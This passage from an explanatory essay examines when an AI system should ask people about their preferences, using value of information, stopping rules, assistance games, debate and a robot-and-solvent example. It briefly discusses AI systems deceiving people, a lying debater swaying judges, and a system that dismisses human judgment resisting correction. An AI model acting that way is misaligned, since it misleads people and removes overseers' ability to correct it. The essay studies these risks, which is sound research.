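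A perfect answer to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 would be worth just as much, because the robot could use it to choose between moving at 2.5 and 7.5. But under the logistic model its value falls to 0.02, while the question about 2.5 and 7.5 is still worth 1.16. As with information gain, whether the robot avoids the indistinguishable pair depends on the answer model, and this dependence is more dangerous for the solvent. When the options differ by 100, the logistic model treats the owner's answer as certain and gives it a value of 50 instead of 5.

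### When to stop asking

Under Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule, a robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. The robot calculates these gains from its model of how people answer, so misjudging their reliability changes when it stops. Suppose each question costs 0.05 bits and the robot has two equally likely hypotheses about its owner. If it assumes that the owner answers correctly 60% of the time, it expects only 0.03 bits from an answer, so it asks nothing. If the owner is actually right 88% of the time, an answer would provide 0.47 bits, but the robot never collects the answers that could correct its mistake.

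If the robot assumes the owner answers correctly 88% of the time but the owner is guessing, the robot keeps asking until one hypothesis is two answers ahead, which takes four questions on average. It then stops, 98% sure of a hypothesis that has a 50% chance of being right.

A natural remedy is for the robot to learn how reliable the person is. But then one answer can make later questions more informative, which the proof behind the stopping rule assumes cannot happen on average. Suppose the robot asks which of two arms is moving faster when it already knows the answer. The person's reply reveals nothing about their values, but it helps the robot decide how much to trust later answers. A robot that counts only information about values would never ask this question. Bıyık and colleagues describe a version that also counts information about the person's consistency, which gives such questions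 some value.

The penalty for asking a question is also hard to set, because there is no obvious way to convert a person's time into bits. Bıyık and colleagues chose it by simulation, at roughly the point where the learned weights had stopped improving. Value of information avoids this difficulty if the designer can express the person's time in the same units as the outcome.

Under value of information, stopping when no single question is worth asking on its own can be a mistake, because two answers together may change a decision that neither could change alone. Suppose the solvent has an 80% chance of working and each adviser is right 75% of the time. If one adviser objects, the robot should still use the solvent, so asking only one is worth nothing. If two independent advisers both object, the robot should not use it, and asking both is worth 6.25.

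Chajewska and colleagues instead stop when the expected loss from the current recommendation falls below a threshold. In the solvent example that loss is 20, so a program with a threshold below 20 would keep asking. But if the program correctly recognises that the answers are useless, the expected loss never falls, and the program never meets the condition for stopping.

### AI systems that keep asking what people want

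Some researchers propose that AI systems should remain unsure about human values and keep asking people about them. They often model this as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI system share a goal but only the person knows what it is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with training on human ratings, which discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. In an assistance game, success depends on the person's true goal rather than on their feedback, so the system gains nothing by deceiving them.

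The value of information is another reason to ask. If a question is free and the system has an accurate model of the answers, asking cannot make the expected outcome worse, because the system can always ignore the answer.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built such an assistant from a language model. It works out several things the user might mean, simulates how each kind of user would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than always asking. Ordinary reasoning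 models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

These results show that asking more does not necessarily help. But the users were language models that had been given their preferences, so none was in the position of the table's owner, who doesn't know whether the solvent is a good idea. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also makes the standard assumption that the person knows the objective.

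There is less reason to ask when the person does not know the answer and the system misjudges how often they are right. The table uses the earlier case, in which the solvent has an 80% chance of working.

| Reliability the robot assumes | Owner's real reliability | What the robot does | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Asks and follows the answer | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | Asks and follows the answer | 35 |
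| 60% | 90% | Uses the solvent without asking | 60 |
| 60% | 55% | Uses the solvent without asking | 60 |

A robot that overrates the owner expects to gain 10 by asking but loses 25, while one that underrates a good adviser misses a gain of 10. For a more powerful system, the second mistake could be worse than the table shows, because a system that wrongly dismisses people's judgment also has no reason to let them correct it.

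In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that researchers need to study which questions people answer well. If people are bad at one kind of question, a system can switch to a more reliable wording, for example by describing risks as frequencies. If no wording works, the system has to treat the answer as unknown. Since AI systems could not yet debate complex topics in ordinary language, Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play the part of the AI.

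Such studies would measure the reliability that value of information depends on, but this is difficult for strange questions. It takes about 400 test answers to measure a rate near 55% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, half the distance between 55% and chance. The tests also need known right answers, which few difficult questions about values have. Researchers would have to test people on checkable questions and hope that the results apply to the rest.

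Errors may also lean in one direction. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, on a 0-to-100 scale. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The limits of the scale might explain part of the 13-point gap, since a careless rating of a prompt that deserves 95 can be much too low but not much too high. Either way, a system that assumes errors cancel out could overestimate how much harm people tolerate.

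### Asking for reasons, splitting the question or waiting

One way to improve an answer is to help the person think. Irving and Askell suggest asking whether someone prefers A or B in light of a particular argument. If a good argument raised the owner's reliability from 55% to 70%, the value of asking about the solvent would rise from 5 to 20. Taking the majority answer of nine people who are each right 55% of the time would raise it only to about 12, even if their errors were independent.

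Whoever chooses the argument can also steer the answer. To counter this, Irving and Askell propose debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. They expect debate to improve the decisions of good judges and worsen those of bad ones. In an informal trial, human experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the non-expert judges sided with the debater who was lying. The judge who was present had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater had not realised. In a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

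Splitting a question can allow each part to go to someone who can answer it. A furniture restorer can say what a solvent does to varnish, and the owner can say how much a slightly paler table would bother them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recommends separating judgments about chatbots in a similar way. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires expertise, while judging whether a phrase is offensive requires evidence about a community's standards.

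Splitting a question into parts helps only if the parts are much easier to answer than the whole. If one wrong part makes the conclusion wrong and each part has a 90% chance of being right, two parts give the right conclusion 81% of the time. Six parts give it only 53% of the time, which is worse than asking the owner the original question.

Waiting may be better than either. If the restorer is coming next week and will know for certain, waiting beats acting on the owner's advice today, as long as more than a tenth of the benefit remains after the delay. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studies an extreme version, in which an AI system can learn nothing about its goal until a person reveals it in full at a random time. A system in that position has good reason to keep its options open. But waiting helps only if someone will eventually know the answer, and some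 decisions cannot wait. Irving and Askell regard inaction as a usually safe fallback, but give the example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other.

If the action is reversible, the system can also act first and let the person correct it. In one of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, users could correct the assistant with little effort, and by the assistant's estimate, asking first often had no advantage. Acting first would not work for the solvent, but it would work for the speed of the robot's arm, since the owner can watch a movement and ask for a slower one.

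Reliability is the wrong measure for some questions. Coyne argues that when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, their answers can count as decisions instead of evidence. One example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. A single annotator has no special authority over this, but a representative group might, if the developers agree to be bound by its answer. A system that selects queries by value of information would stop asking once it could predict the group's vote, but the prediction would lack the vote's authority.
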